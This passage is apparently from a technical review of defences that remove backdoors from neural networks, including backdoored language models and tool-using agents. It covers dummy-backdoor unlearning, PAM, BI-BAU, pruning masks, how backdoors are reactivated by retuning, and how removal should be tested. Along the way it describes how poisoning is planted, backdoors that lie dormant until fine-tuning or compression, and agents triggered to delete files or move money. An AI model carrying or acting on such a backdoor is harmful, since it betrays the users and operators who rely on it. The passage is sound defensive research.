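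They measured only the attack success rate of the original triggers after the 20 steps and did not test for reactivation, so their results show suppression at most. Some of their scoring rules are also strict enough to miss a weakened backdoor. For example, the capitals backdoor counts as having failed if the output contains a single lower-case letter.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

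Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoor and then remove it, which might also remove the attacker's. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) on models whose backdoor made them comply with harmful requests. They planted a second backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger.

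Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoor fell from between 55% and 93% to 7% or less. The removal data consisted of refusals, but a comparison on Llama suggests that a general increase in refusals explains only part of this drop. Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy trigger left the ASR at 58%, 88% and 24% for the three kinds of trigger, compared with 1%, 7% and 2% for the full method.

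The two backdoors also seem to have shared a mechanism from the start. In a Llama model with a random string as its trigger, the word "BadMagic" made the model comply with 33% of harmful requests before anyone had trained it on that word, compared with 5% without any trigger. But the defender has to guess what the attacker's backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

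Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same idea on tool-using agents. Their triggers included the user's location and the language of the request, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money. Here the defender's backdoor did something different from the attacker's.

Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Another 19% were rerouted, so the old trigger now set off the defender's chosen action. About 10% survived in part and 15% in full. The paper presents the last three figures as counts from 115 experiments, but they fit the 56% only if the total is 100. It is unclear how much the second backdoor itself contributed, because the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning might also have erased many of the originals.

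Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that still worked. The original trigger's ASR ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, though in many of these the trigger had probably stopped working at the earlier step. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In that case, planting a further backdoor on top erased only about 36% of them. When the defender knew one of the triggers and unlearned it, 52 of the 60 accompanying backdoors also stopped working.

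### Traces after unlearning

To measure recognition separately from the malicious action, Huang and colleagues had also trained their agents to announce when they recognised a trigger. After one form of unlearning, the agents still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out the action. The unlearning had explicitly trained them to do this, so the result shows that recognition and action can be separated, but it gives little evidence about whether unlearning separates them without such training.

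One repaired agent behaved normally when given the attacker's trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the most likely words decoded from its intermediate layers. This may indicate a dormant backdoor. However, similar words appeared in the original backdoored agent for a harmless internet address that did not activate the backdoor, so they don't show that the repaired agent still recognised the trigger.

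Failing to find traces of a backdoor can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues report that triggered and untriggered prompts became indistinguishable inside their models after NEEDLE, the projection defence. But they compared activations only along the backdoor direction, which NEEDLE had deleted, and the refusal directions, so the backdoor could have left a difference in another direction.

Retraining would be more informative than either observation. For the defences that plant and remove a second backdoor, the pirate experiment suggests an easy first step of continuing ordinary fine-tuning without poisoned examples and testing at regular intervals whether the attacker's trigger still works.

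## Defences designed to withstand reactivation

Most of the defences described so far aim to stop the original trigger, and their designers did not measure how easily the backdoor would return. Min and colleagues measured this and used the results to design a defence called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). Zhu and colleagues, who repeated the retuning test with ten attacks, later developed a defence called BI-BAU. Against some attacks, models repaired with these defences were almost as hard to retune as a model that had never been poisoned. This is the best evidence that a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, although neither defence does so consistently.

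### Path-Aware Minimization

PAM is a form of fine-tuning. The defender uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct a plausible trigger, then trains the model on clean images and on images with the reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. BTI-DBF alone trains on much the same data, yet its models easily relearned the backdoor. Min and colleagues argue that such training settles too early, on weights where the trigger fails but which are still close to the weights of a model with a working backdoor.

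PAM therefore measures the error somewhere else. At each step it moves from the current weights W a short way back towards the backdoored weights W₀, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to W:

$$\tilde W=W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde W)$$

Here η is the learning rate and ρ is the length of the step back. It is a fixed length, not a share of the distance between the two models. (Training starts at W₀, where the direction back is undefined, so an implementation has to treat the first step separately.)

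Take a model with a single weight w, which is the trigger's push towards "aeroplane". It is 10 in the backdoored model, and the rest of the image favours "dog" by 2. With only these two classes, the error on a dog with the trigger and its gradient are:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\log\big(1+e^{\,w-2}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}'(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2-w}}$$

Suppose training has already reduced w to 0, so the trigger no longer works. The gradient at w = 0 is 0.12, so ordinary fine-tuning with a learning rate of 1 moves w to −0.12. PAM with ρ = 3 computes the gradient at w = 3, where the trigger still works. That gradient is 0.73, so w moves from 0 to −0.73.

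If both methods stop when the gradient they use falls to 0.01, ordinary fine-tuning ends at w = −2.6 and PAM at w = −5.6. PAM ends exactly ρ further from the backdoored weight, so retuning has further to go before w exceeds 2 and the trigger works again. The trigger would have no effect at w = 0, but PAM goes well past that point, and at −5.6 the trigger counts strongly against "aeroplane". In this toy model, PAM resists retuning because it gives the trigger a large negative weight.

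### How close PAM comes to a never-poisoned model

The table gives averages over the four attacks that Min and colleagues used, or three on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet:

| Setting | Clean accuracy lost to PAM, in points | Never-poisoned, retuned ASR | BTI-DBF, retuned ASR | PAM, retuned ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 1.9 | 2.73% | 92.1% | 4.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | −0.2 | 2.73% | 92.3% | 3.73% |
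| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 5% poisoned | 1.8 | 3.79% | 89.6% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161, 5% poisoned | 1.8 | 3.12% | 68.1% | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 3.3 | 0.85% | 58.6% | 0.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | 4.9 | 1.36% | 61.2% | 7.48% |

On CIFAR-100, the PAM models were practically as hard to retune as the never-poisoned model, and on CIFAR-10 they came close. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate for SSBA returned to 14.3%, compared with 2.7% in the never-poisoned model, and for BadNets to 7.8%, compared with 0.8%. Some of the backdoor probably survived on Tiny ImageNet, though far less than after BTI-DBF.

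The text of the paper is slightly more favourable than its tables. It gives an average ASR below 4.5% across the three datasets, which is true of the mean of the six settings (4.4%) but not of four of the settings individually. It also puts the loss of clean accuracy at around 2%, which fits CIFAR-10 but not the two harder datasets. (The small gain at 10% poisoning arose because the label-consistent attack had damaged one of the models, and fine-tuning repaired it.)

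Any sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning might have worked as well as PAM. To check this, the team combined BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation, the method behind FT-SAM. This method also computes the gradient at a shifted point, but does not choose that point to lie closer to the backdoored weights. After retuning, the ASR of the four models averaged 96.5%. One had failed the usual test before retuning, but the other three had passed, and their ASR rose back to between 92% and 100%. PAM therefore seems to work because of its step towards the backdoored weights.

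The length of that step matters too. For Blended on CIFAR-10:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A never-poisoned model reached 8.1% after the same retuning, so PAM with a ρ of 0.5 or more made the model harder to retune than one that never had a backdoor. The counterweight in the toy model would produce this result, but the absence of a backdoor alone would not. The comparison is slightly unreliable because the control's result for Blended varies between experiments.

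On CIFAR-10, the team set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for the other two attacks, but a real defender would not know which attack was used. The team suggests choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%, which doesn't require knowing the attack. For Blended, this rule would allow a ρ of 0.7, which gives almost the same result as 0.5.

### BI-BAU: removal as deliberate forgetting

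A network that learns several tasks in turn often forgets the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu and colleagues try to use this against backdoors. They treat a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks, classifying ordinary images and responding to the trigger, and they design a third task that makes it forget how to respond to the trigger.

According to their analysis, this unlearning task should move the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the backdoor. It should also be orthogonal to the clean task, moving the weights at right angles to the changes that ordinary classification required. Suppose training on ordinary images moved two weights by (4, 0) and the backdoor moved them by (0, 3). Moving them by (0, −3) meets both conditions. If the backdoor had instead moved them by (2, 3), no move could meet both. Moving them by (−2, −3) would still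 restore the clean weights, but going further in that direction would start to damage ordinary classification. The team describes attacks like the second one as having low orthogonality.

They define complete unlearning as giving the same outputs as a never-poisoned model on both clean and triggered images. This is weaker than removal because it covers only the original trigger and not relearning. Their proof concludes that unlearning must exactly reverse the weight changes that created the backdoor, but this doesn't follow. If the trigger's effect is the sum of two weights, 3 and 0, unlearning could reduce the first to 0 or the second to −3. Both changes give the right outputs, but the second leaves the original weight of 3 in place.

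The defender has neither the trigger nor a never-poisoned model, so BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) estimates substitutes for them in alternation:

1. Hold the model under repair fixed. For each clean image, search for a change of at most 25 brightness levels that makes the original backdoored model err while the model under repair still gives the correct label. The search favours changes that shift the image's features in the direction in which the two models' final layers differ.
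2. Hold the altered images fixed. Train the model on them with their correct labels, together with the clean images.
3. Go back to the first step with the updated model.

The defence uses the model under repair as a substitute for the never-poisoned model, and this substitute should improve with each round. If it does, the altered images increasingly resemble real triggered images, which a backdoored model misclassifies but a never-poisoned model classifies correctly.

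BI-BAU's second step trains the model with two penalties. One discourages changes to weights that ordinary classification relies on, and the other, like PAM, pushes the backdoor's weights away from their values in the backdoored model. For a single weight that has moved a distance d, the second penalty is 1/(1 + Fd²), where F measures how much the weight matters for the altered images. With F at 4, the penalty is 1 if the weight has not moved, 0.5 after a move of 0.5 and 0.1 after a move of 1.5.

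The team tested what these parts contribute on four attacks. Plain adversarial training lowered the average ASR to 5.3%, but retuning raised it to 65.7%. With the parts aimed at the backdoor included, retuning raised it only to 6.8%. Resistance to adversarial examples is therefore not enough to stop a backdoor from returning. The team added the guided search and the distance penalty together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the difference.

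### PAM and BI-BAU in the same test

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with PAM and with idealised unlearning, their version of exact purification. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that doesn't need to know the target class, which had the lower average here.

| Attack | Idealised unlearning, retuned | PAM, before | PAM, retuned | BI-BAU, before | BI-BAU, retuned |
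|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 0.4% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Refool | 70.8% | 6.7% | 82.5% | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Input-Aware | 0.8% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| SSBA | 26.1% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 4.0% | 69.6% | 0.5% | 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 2.6% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 9.9% | 20.9% |
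| Adap-Blend | 0.0% | 54.7% | 72.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0% | 28.4% | 45.6% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Average | 10.04% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |

SIG and Narcissus poison only images of the target class and keep their correct labels. Narcissus needs just 25 poisoned images. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch leave the correct label on some of the triggered training images, which makes the backdoor harder to distinguish from ordinary features.

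BI-BAU is clearly the best of the practical defences in this test, but for most attacks a defender who knew the trigger, as idealised unlearning assumes, would do much better. The team concludes from the averages that BI-BAU comes close to idealised unlearning, but Refool and SSBA account for nearly all of the idealised method's 10.04% average. On the other eight attacks, the idealised method averages 0.4% and BI-BAU 13.3%.

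The Refool row also bears on the earlier question about two poisoned images, because it shows that they are not enough to teach Refool to every model. After BI-BAU, they produced an ASR of only 11.6%.

PAM did badly against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. After PAM, the ASR for all three was below 7%, which passes the usual test, but retuning raised it to between 70% and 83%. The paper's explanation is that PAM depends on BTI-DBF, which cannot reconstruct triggers that overlap with ordinary features. This is plausible for SIG, where BTI-DBF left the ASR at 83%. For Narcissus, the paper gives BTI-DBF's ASR as 80.88%, but its table lists that figure for Neural Cleanse and 1.44% for BTI-DBF.

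The BadNets result is harder to explain. With 10% of the data poisoned and five images for retuning, Min and colleagues measured 1.5% after PAM, while the second team measured 58.1% and still listed BadNets among the attacks that PAM withstands. The second team doesn't say which ρ it used. It was also comparing PAM with its own method, so it had little reason to tune PAM carefully. A neutral team should repeat the comparison. However, PAM's original evaluation didn't include Refool, SIG or Narcissus.

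Both defences did worse on Tiny ImageNet. After retuning, attack success against this version of BI-BAU averaged 31.9%, with SIG reaching 96.7% and Narcissus 66.7%. The average was 64.6% for PAM and 4.2% for idealised unlearning. BI-BAU also lowered average clean accuracy from 47.8% to 36.3%, compared with a loss of about six points on CIFAR-10. With the version that knows the target class, attack success after retuning averaged 13.5%, but clean accuracy fell slightly more.

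### Settings chosen for the attack

BI-BAU has a setting, k, that balances how strongly the defence acts on the backdoor against clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues set k to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two Adap attacks. For these five harder attacks, they also raised the learning rate fivefold and cut the weight of the penalty that protects ordinary classification to a hundredth of its usual value.

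A real defender doesn't know which attack she faces, so she could not choose the settings to suit it. If she always used the gentler settings, more of the backdoor would survive, and the paper's plots show that this matters most for attacks such as Narcissus and Adap-Blend. If she always used the harsher ones, she would probably lose accuracy on models that didn't need them. The averages in the table therefore overstate what BI-BAU would achieve in practice.

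The team also tested BI-BAU against an attacker who knows about the defence. During poisoning, this attacker trains the model to give triggered images nearly the same features as real images of the target class, so that unlearning the triggered images also damages performance on the real ones. The backdoor didn't return, with an ASR of 7.7% after retuning, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%, which is too low for most people to want to use the model.

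This attacker adapts only how she plants the backdoor. She then uses the same retuning and query-based attacks as before, with the same few poisoned images. An attacker who also adapted the reactivation, for example by changing the trigger or the amount of retraining, would be a harder test.

### Cutting the backdoor out with an invertible mask

PAM and BI-BAU change weights throughout the network. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* instead tries to find the channels that carry the backdoor and switch them off. (A channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces.) Its method, IMS, learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel, a and s, and computes a mask m and an inverse mask m̄ from them:

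$$m=\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big),\qquad \bar m=\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, and a large k (unrelated to the k in BI-BAU) makes the rise steep. If s is 0, a channel whose a is near 1 is on under the mask and off under the inverse, and a channel whose a is near 0 does the opposite. If s is 1, the channel is on under both. The mask should keep the channels needed for ordinary classification, and the inverse should keep those needed for the backdoor, with many channels shared by both.

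IMS first learns a mask that preserves ordinary classification and an inverse mask that destroys it. It then searches for changes to clean images that alter the full model's prediction and produce the same new prediction under the inverse mask. Because the inverse mask removes the channels needed for ordinary classification, these changes should work through the backdoor. Finally, IMS adjusts the masks until the pruned model classifies the altered images correctly. The search does seem to find the backdoor, since in most of the experiments the altered images were classified as the attacker's target class more often than chance would predict, and the final ASR was lower when more of them were.

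The paper covers 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. With 100 clean images per class, the median ASR was 4.2% for IMS, 16.7% for ANP and 3.3% for FT-SAM. FT-SAM also did better on clean accuracy and on restoring correct labels. IMS has an advantage when clean images are scarce. With two per class, its median recovery difference ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.55 for FT-SAM. In a small trial on vision transformers, IMS mostly failed against Input-Aware, leaving the ASR at 67% or more.

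These medians cover only the original trigger, and the paper discusses reactivation in an appendix. IMS carries a risk that PAM and BI-BAU were designed to avoid, because the channels it keeps retain their backdoored weights. If the mask misses part of the backdoor, retuning can build on what remains. ANP prunes in a similar way, and most of the backdoors it was used against came back.

### What passing the tests can show

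BI-BAU also did well against the query-based attack, with an average ASR of 5.75%, compared with 30.72% for PAM. This mostly follows from its resistance to retuning. The attack imitates a retuned copy of the defended model, so it has little effect when retuning has hardly restored the backdoor. Min and colleagues left some defences out of their query-based tests for this reason. An attacker could overcome this limitation by retuning her copy on more poisoned images.

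Zhu and colleagues also offer as evidence the backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how similar a defended model is internally to the backdoored one. On their rescaled version, a never-poisoned model would score 0.12. Over seven attacks, BI-BAU averages 0.11 and SAU averages 0.12, but after retuning the backdoors returned to an average of 80% with SAU, compared with 10% with BI-BAU. Because the two defences have almost the same coefficient despite this difference, the coefficient can't show that either of them removed the backdoor.

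PAM and BI-BAU are both well suited to the remaining test, retuning, because they push a model's weights away from the backdoored ones. A model can pass because none of the backdoor is left, or because its weights are now too far from the backdoored ones for five epochs of retuning to restore what remains. The amount of retraining therefore matters, as it did for Fu and Gao's adapters after two-sided erasure. Min and colleagues compared PAM with a never-poisoned model at only one dose of retuning for each attack, and the BI-BAU results don't include a never-poisoned model.

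The evidence for removal is strongest for PAM on CIFAR-100, where the repaired and never-poisoned models responded almost identically to three different attacks. Even there, PAM's training against a reconstructed trigger could hide a surviving backdoor connection, as with exact purification.

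## How to test whether a backdoor is gone

A sound evaluation of a defended model should test several amounts of retuning, whereas Min and colleagues used only one for each attack. It also needs a control that has gone through the same defence. Finally, it should rule out simpler explanations for a low ASR, starting with the possibility that the backdoor never worked.

### Check the original trigger before and after the defence

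Planting a backdoor sometimes fails. Xu and colleagues trained 11 CIFAR-10 models with the WaNet attack, each with a different random seed. Before any defence, the trigger worked on 94 to 99% of images in eight of the models, but on only 37%, 64% and 75% in the other three. Those three had normal accuracy on clean images, so only a test with the trigger could show that the backdoor was weak. A defence tested on one of them would look more effective than it was, because the attack had already partly failed.

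After the defence, the ASR of the original trigger should be close to that of a never-poisoned model. If it isn't, the backdoor is still active and the defence has failed the usual test, so there is no need for a reactivation attack. Clean accuracy also needs a lower limit, because a model that can only guess no longer responds to the trigger. Xu and colleagues count a repair as successful only if the ASR is at most 5% and clean accuracy stays within 20 points of its earlier value. With language models, the evaluator should score the behaviour instead of matching an exact string, since matching can miss a slightly reworded refusal and make the backdoor look removed.

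A test must choose the defence's settings using only information that a real defender has. BackdoorBench chooses how much ANP prunes by looking at the attack success rate (ASR) on the test set, which can't be measured without the trigger. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that never uses the ASR. With their rule, ANP lowered the clean accuracy of never-poisoned models by 6.44 points in the BadNets experiments, compared with 2.49 points before.

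### Put a never-poisoned twin through the same defence

Running a reactivation attack on an ordinary never-poisoned model measures how well the attack works without a backdoor. Running it on a never-poisoned model that has gone through the same defence also accounts for any effect of the defence itself in making the model easier to fool or retrain.

On Tiny ImageNet, for example, the white-box search by Zhu, Liang and Wu reached 71% on defended models and 40% on a never-poisoned one. If the search had reached 55% on never-poisoned models put through the same defences, 15 points of that 31-point gap would be due to the defences and 16 to the backdoors.

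Xu and colleagues use a control model they call a twin. They train it with the same network, settings and random seed as the backdoored model, but replace each poisoned image with the original. They then apply the same defence to both models. They named the method TARE, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

Xu and colleagues report results for clean accuracy but not for reactivation attacks. In their BadNets experiments, seven defences lowered the accuracy of backdoored models by 2.34 points on average and that of the twins by 1.98. The difference is 0.36 points, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.98. One defence, SAU, lowered the twins' accuracy more than the backdoored models' (2.70 points against 1.39). Comparing only the accuracies after the defence gives a larger difference of 2.42 points, because the twins started 2.06 points higher. Xu and colleagues report both differences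 and don't claim that either measures the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor. But much of the loss that a results table records as the effect of removing a backdoor would occur in any model given the defence. Much of a model's vulnerability to reactivation after a defence could likewise occur in any model given that defence.

The method needs two adjustments before it can serve as a control for reactivation. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images. This hardly affects accuracy, since using truly unpoisoned twins changed the results by at most 0.35 points. But a retuning attack on CIFAR-10 uses only about one to ten poisoned images, so a twin already trained on ten might learn the backdoor more easily.

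The other adjustment is for defences that act only when they detect something. In one set of experiments, Neural Cleanse left ten of 14 twins unchanged, so those twins could not be used to measure the effect of its repair. When Xu and colleagues forced the repair on every twin, the twins' accuracy fell by 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 for backdoored models. A reactivation test should use twins repaired in this way as its control.

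### Keep the defender's data separate from the attacker's

Xu and colleagues also discovered a serious error in their own experiments. Their code chose the attacker's images and the defender's clean images with the same call to the same random sequence, so the two sets were identical. The defender therefore fine-tuned on exactly the images that the attacker had mislabelled, now with their correct labels, which made the repair unrealistically easy. They fixed the code and repeated the affected experiments:

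| Result | Overlapping data | Separate data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 repairs that brought the ASR to 5% or less | 47 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| The same, for one version of Fine-Pruning | 18 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Removal estimate, CIFAR-10 | +1.05 points | +0.02 points |
| Removal estimate, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.24 points | +1.37 points |

The removal estimate is how much more accuracy the defence took from the backdoored model than from the twin. On CIFAR-10 the corrected interval runs from −0.31 to +0.34, so the apparent extra loss disappeared. For the language model the correction went in the opposite direction, so nobody could have adjusted the old figures without rerunning the experiments. The first two rows matter more for judging defences, because they show that shared data can make a failed repair pass the usual test.

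The source of the clean data matters even without such an error. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven defences against seven attacks with several kinds of clean data. These included images from the training set, held-out images from the same source, images with altered brightness, synthetic images and, for CIFAR-10, similar photographs from ImageNet. Each set was 5% the size of the training data.

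Images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best, but sometimes left the backdoor working, notably when the defence was plain fine-tuning and the attack was Blended. Unfamiliar images could weaken such a backdoor further, perhaps by pushing the weights away from their backdoored values. They also lowered clean accuracy and sometimes made the attack success rate more erratic for attacks the defence already handled well. ANP, which changes little of the model, lost less accuracy than defences based on fine-tuning.

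Training images made repair easier in one study and sometimes harder in the other, probably because of the labels the model had learned for them. Wei and colleagues used images the model had already learned with the correct labels, so there was little error left to correct. Xu and colleagues accidentally used images it had learned with the wrong labels. An evaluation should therefore state where the defender's data came from and include at least one set the model was not trained on.

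### Report curves instead of single doses

The dose of a reactivation attack is the size of the change to the image, the number of queries, or the number of poisoned examples and epochs. A large enough dose plants a backdoor in any model, as happened with Fu and Gao's base model. The evaluator should therefore start at zero and raise the dose until the attack also works on the twin.

For retuning, the curve should include a dose of zero, meaning further training on clean data alone, because that was enough to bring the backdoor back in the models that had learned to talk like pirates. For a trigger search, it should include small image changes, where an ordinary classifier is still hard to fool.

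Curves also show how much a surviving backdoor helps an attacker. If the defended model reaches an ASR of 50% with four poisoned images and its twin needs 18, the backdoor saves the attacker 14 images. If the twin needs only five, the backdoor saves just one, even though a test at exactly four images might show a large gap. Two curves that stay close over the whole range would be good evidence that the defence removed the backdoor, at least for that attack.

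### Change the trigger and the attacker

The evaluator should repeat the retuning test with an unrelated trigger that the defence has not trained the model to ignore, such as the green triangle suggested earlier. The evaluator should also test the defence against attacks that its designers did not use, since several of these exposed weaknesses in PAM.

The test set should also include simple attacks, because a defence that works against a sophisticated attack may still fail against a crude one. Abad and colleagues found that the defence Compatibility Clustering left an average ASR of 93.8% for BadNets on CIFAR-100, although BadNets is the oldest and most visible of the attacks they tried.

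An attacker who knows the defence can adapt how she plants the backdoor and how she revives it, so a full test should cover both. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 55% of the papers at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker of some kind.

Testers should also state what the attacker could read, change and obtain for each result, because a label such as "query-based" does not make this clear.

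### Repeat the training as well as the test

Suppose an evaluator applies the same defence to a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and its twin, retunes both on five poisoned images, and tests them on 9,000 triggered images. The backdoored model answers "aeroplane" on 2,700 images and the twin on 1,800, so their attack success rates are 30% and 20%. (All counts in this example are made up.) The standard error of the difference is:

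$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{9000}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{9000}}\approx0.0064$$

The 95% interval is 10 points plus or minus 1.3, which looks like clear evidence that the backdoor survived. But this interval only accounts for the choice of test images. Training a network also involves random starting weights, a random order of images and a random choice of images to poison. Another pair of models could give quite different results, so the evaluator trains four more pairs:

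| Pair | Backdoored model, defended and retuned | Twin, defended and retuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 (30%) | 1,800 (20%) |
| 2 | 1,080 (12%) | 810 (9%) |
| 3 | 4,050 (45%) | 1,260 (14%) |
| 4 | 1,980 (22%) | 3,060 (34%) |
| 5 | 3,690 (41%) | 2,070 (23%) |
| Mean | 30% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 13.5 points | 9.5 points |

The average difference is still 10 points, but its standard error is now √(13.5²/5 + 9.5²/5), or about 7.4 points. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 27 points. In the fourth pair, the twin learned the backdoor better than the model that previously had it.

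More test images would hardly help. The variance of a group's average ASR is roughly:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}$$

Here σ is the spread between trained models, m is the number of models, n is the number of test images per model, and p is the average ASR. For the backdoored group, the left-hand term is more than 36 squared percentage points and the right-hand term is about 0.05. Testing ten times as many images per model would shrink only the right-hand term. With 20 pairs instead of five, and the same averages and spreads, the interval would narrow, running from about 2.5 to 17.5 points.

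The same defence can give very different results on separately trained models. Xu and colleagues applied one fine-tuning defence to 14 separately trained BadNets models. At one learning rate, the attack success rate averaged 61.3% but ranged from below 5% to 91.4%. At a higher rate, all 14 models ended below 5%. How the attacker trained the model also matters. In another set of BadNets experiments, three defences succeeded in all 33 cases when the learning rate fell during the original training, but in only 15 of 33 when it stayed constant. Xu and colleagues therefore treat a complete rerun of the poisoning, the twin and the defence as one observation. Giving both models in a pair the same seed did not narrow their intervals.

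An interval that includes zero is not by itself evidence of removal. The interval from −7 to 27, for example, is compatible with either no surviving backdoor or a strong one. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say five points. If the whole interval lies below that threshold, the result supports removal at that dose. If the whole interval lies above zero, the backdoor is easier to revive than to create, although the advantage may be small. Any other result is inconclusive, and the evaluator should test more models.

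### What published evaluations leave out

Most published work is far from this standard, according to the November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues. Of the 183 papers they read, only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and nine measured how well the attack's traces were hidden. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model that was never poisoned.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used only these two datasets, which is a much stronger claim and may be a slip. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

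They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 15 defences and five attacks, which took over 170 days of computing time. Results became much worse as the datasets got harder:

| Dataset | Best results, averaged over several settings |
|---|---|
| MNIST | NAD and PDB (a defence applied during training) left an ASR of about 10 to 18%, with 92 to 99% clean accuracy |
| CIFAR-100 | NAD did best overall, with an ASR of about 25% and clean accuracy in the mid-60s to mid-70s on convolutional networks |
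| ImageNet-1K | Only Metasift worked, with an ASR of 1% or less and roughly 66 to 80% clean accuracy |

None of the defences that repair a finished model succeeded on ImageNet-1K. Metasift is not one of these, because it works on the data before training. Some repairs left the backdoor working, while others, including NAD and I-BAU, destroyed much of the model's accuracy. Even on CIFAR-100 models trained without poisoned data, clean accuracy averaged only 39.6% after I-BAU, compared with 68.3% after NAD.

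These figures probably make the defences look somewhat worse than they are. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, most of which its designers had chosen for other datasets, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate several methods. But defenders who know neither the attack nor the trigger would often have to use the default settings too.

They then repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated considerably for more than half. They recommend repeated runs, tests on models without a backdoor, and a range of attacks from simple to adaptive. None of their 11 recommendations is to try to revive the backdoor.

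### Look at each class separately

Average clean accuracy can hide severe damage to a few classes. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, and small gains in other classes can cancel that out. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found such a case on CIFAR-100. The D3 defence reduced the ASR of the Input-Aware attack to 0.05% and raised average accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

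Choosing the worst of 100 classes tends to exaggerate the loss, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If every class had 70% accuracy and the model's answers before and after the repair were unrelated, the worst class would lose about 16 points by chance. The answers are related, so the loss from chance should be smaller. A loss of 24 to 26 points is therefore probably real, but the losses of around ten points that Song and colleagues report for some other repairs may be partly noise. They compare each model with itself before the repair, so they would need a twin to show how much of the damage the defence would do to any model.

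Class-level accuracy can also help explain a low ASR. After ANP repaired a BadNets model on CIFAR-100, average accuracy was down 1.91 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class was down 52 points. A model that has become less likely to predict the target class will have a lower ASR even if the trigger still pushes predictions towards that class. Later training that restores accuracy on the class could also restore the backdoor, so a large loss in one class is a reason to run further tests. However, the class with the largest loss isn't reliably the target. In 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues studied, the target class never lost the most accuracy.

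### Retest after every change to the model

Some published backdoors pass the usual test before anyone applies a defence, because they stay inactive until the model changes. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) describes one that did not respond to its trigger until the model had ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another that became active once the model's owner had removed the influence of selected training records, a procedure developers use to honour requests to delete data.

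Compression can have the same effect. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision (quantisation) or remove some of them (pruning) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Yang, Xu and colleagues evaluated defences against backdoors that only appear after one of these steps in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. They applied each defence to the original model, compressed the result to 8-bit precision or pruned half of its weights, and then measured the ASR. Testing the uncompressed model would not have shown whether the defences worked, because these backdoors are inactive before compression.

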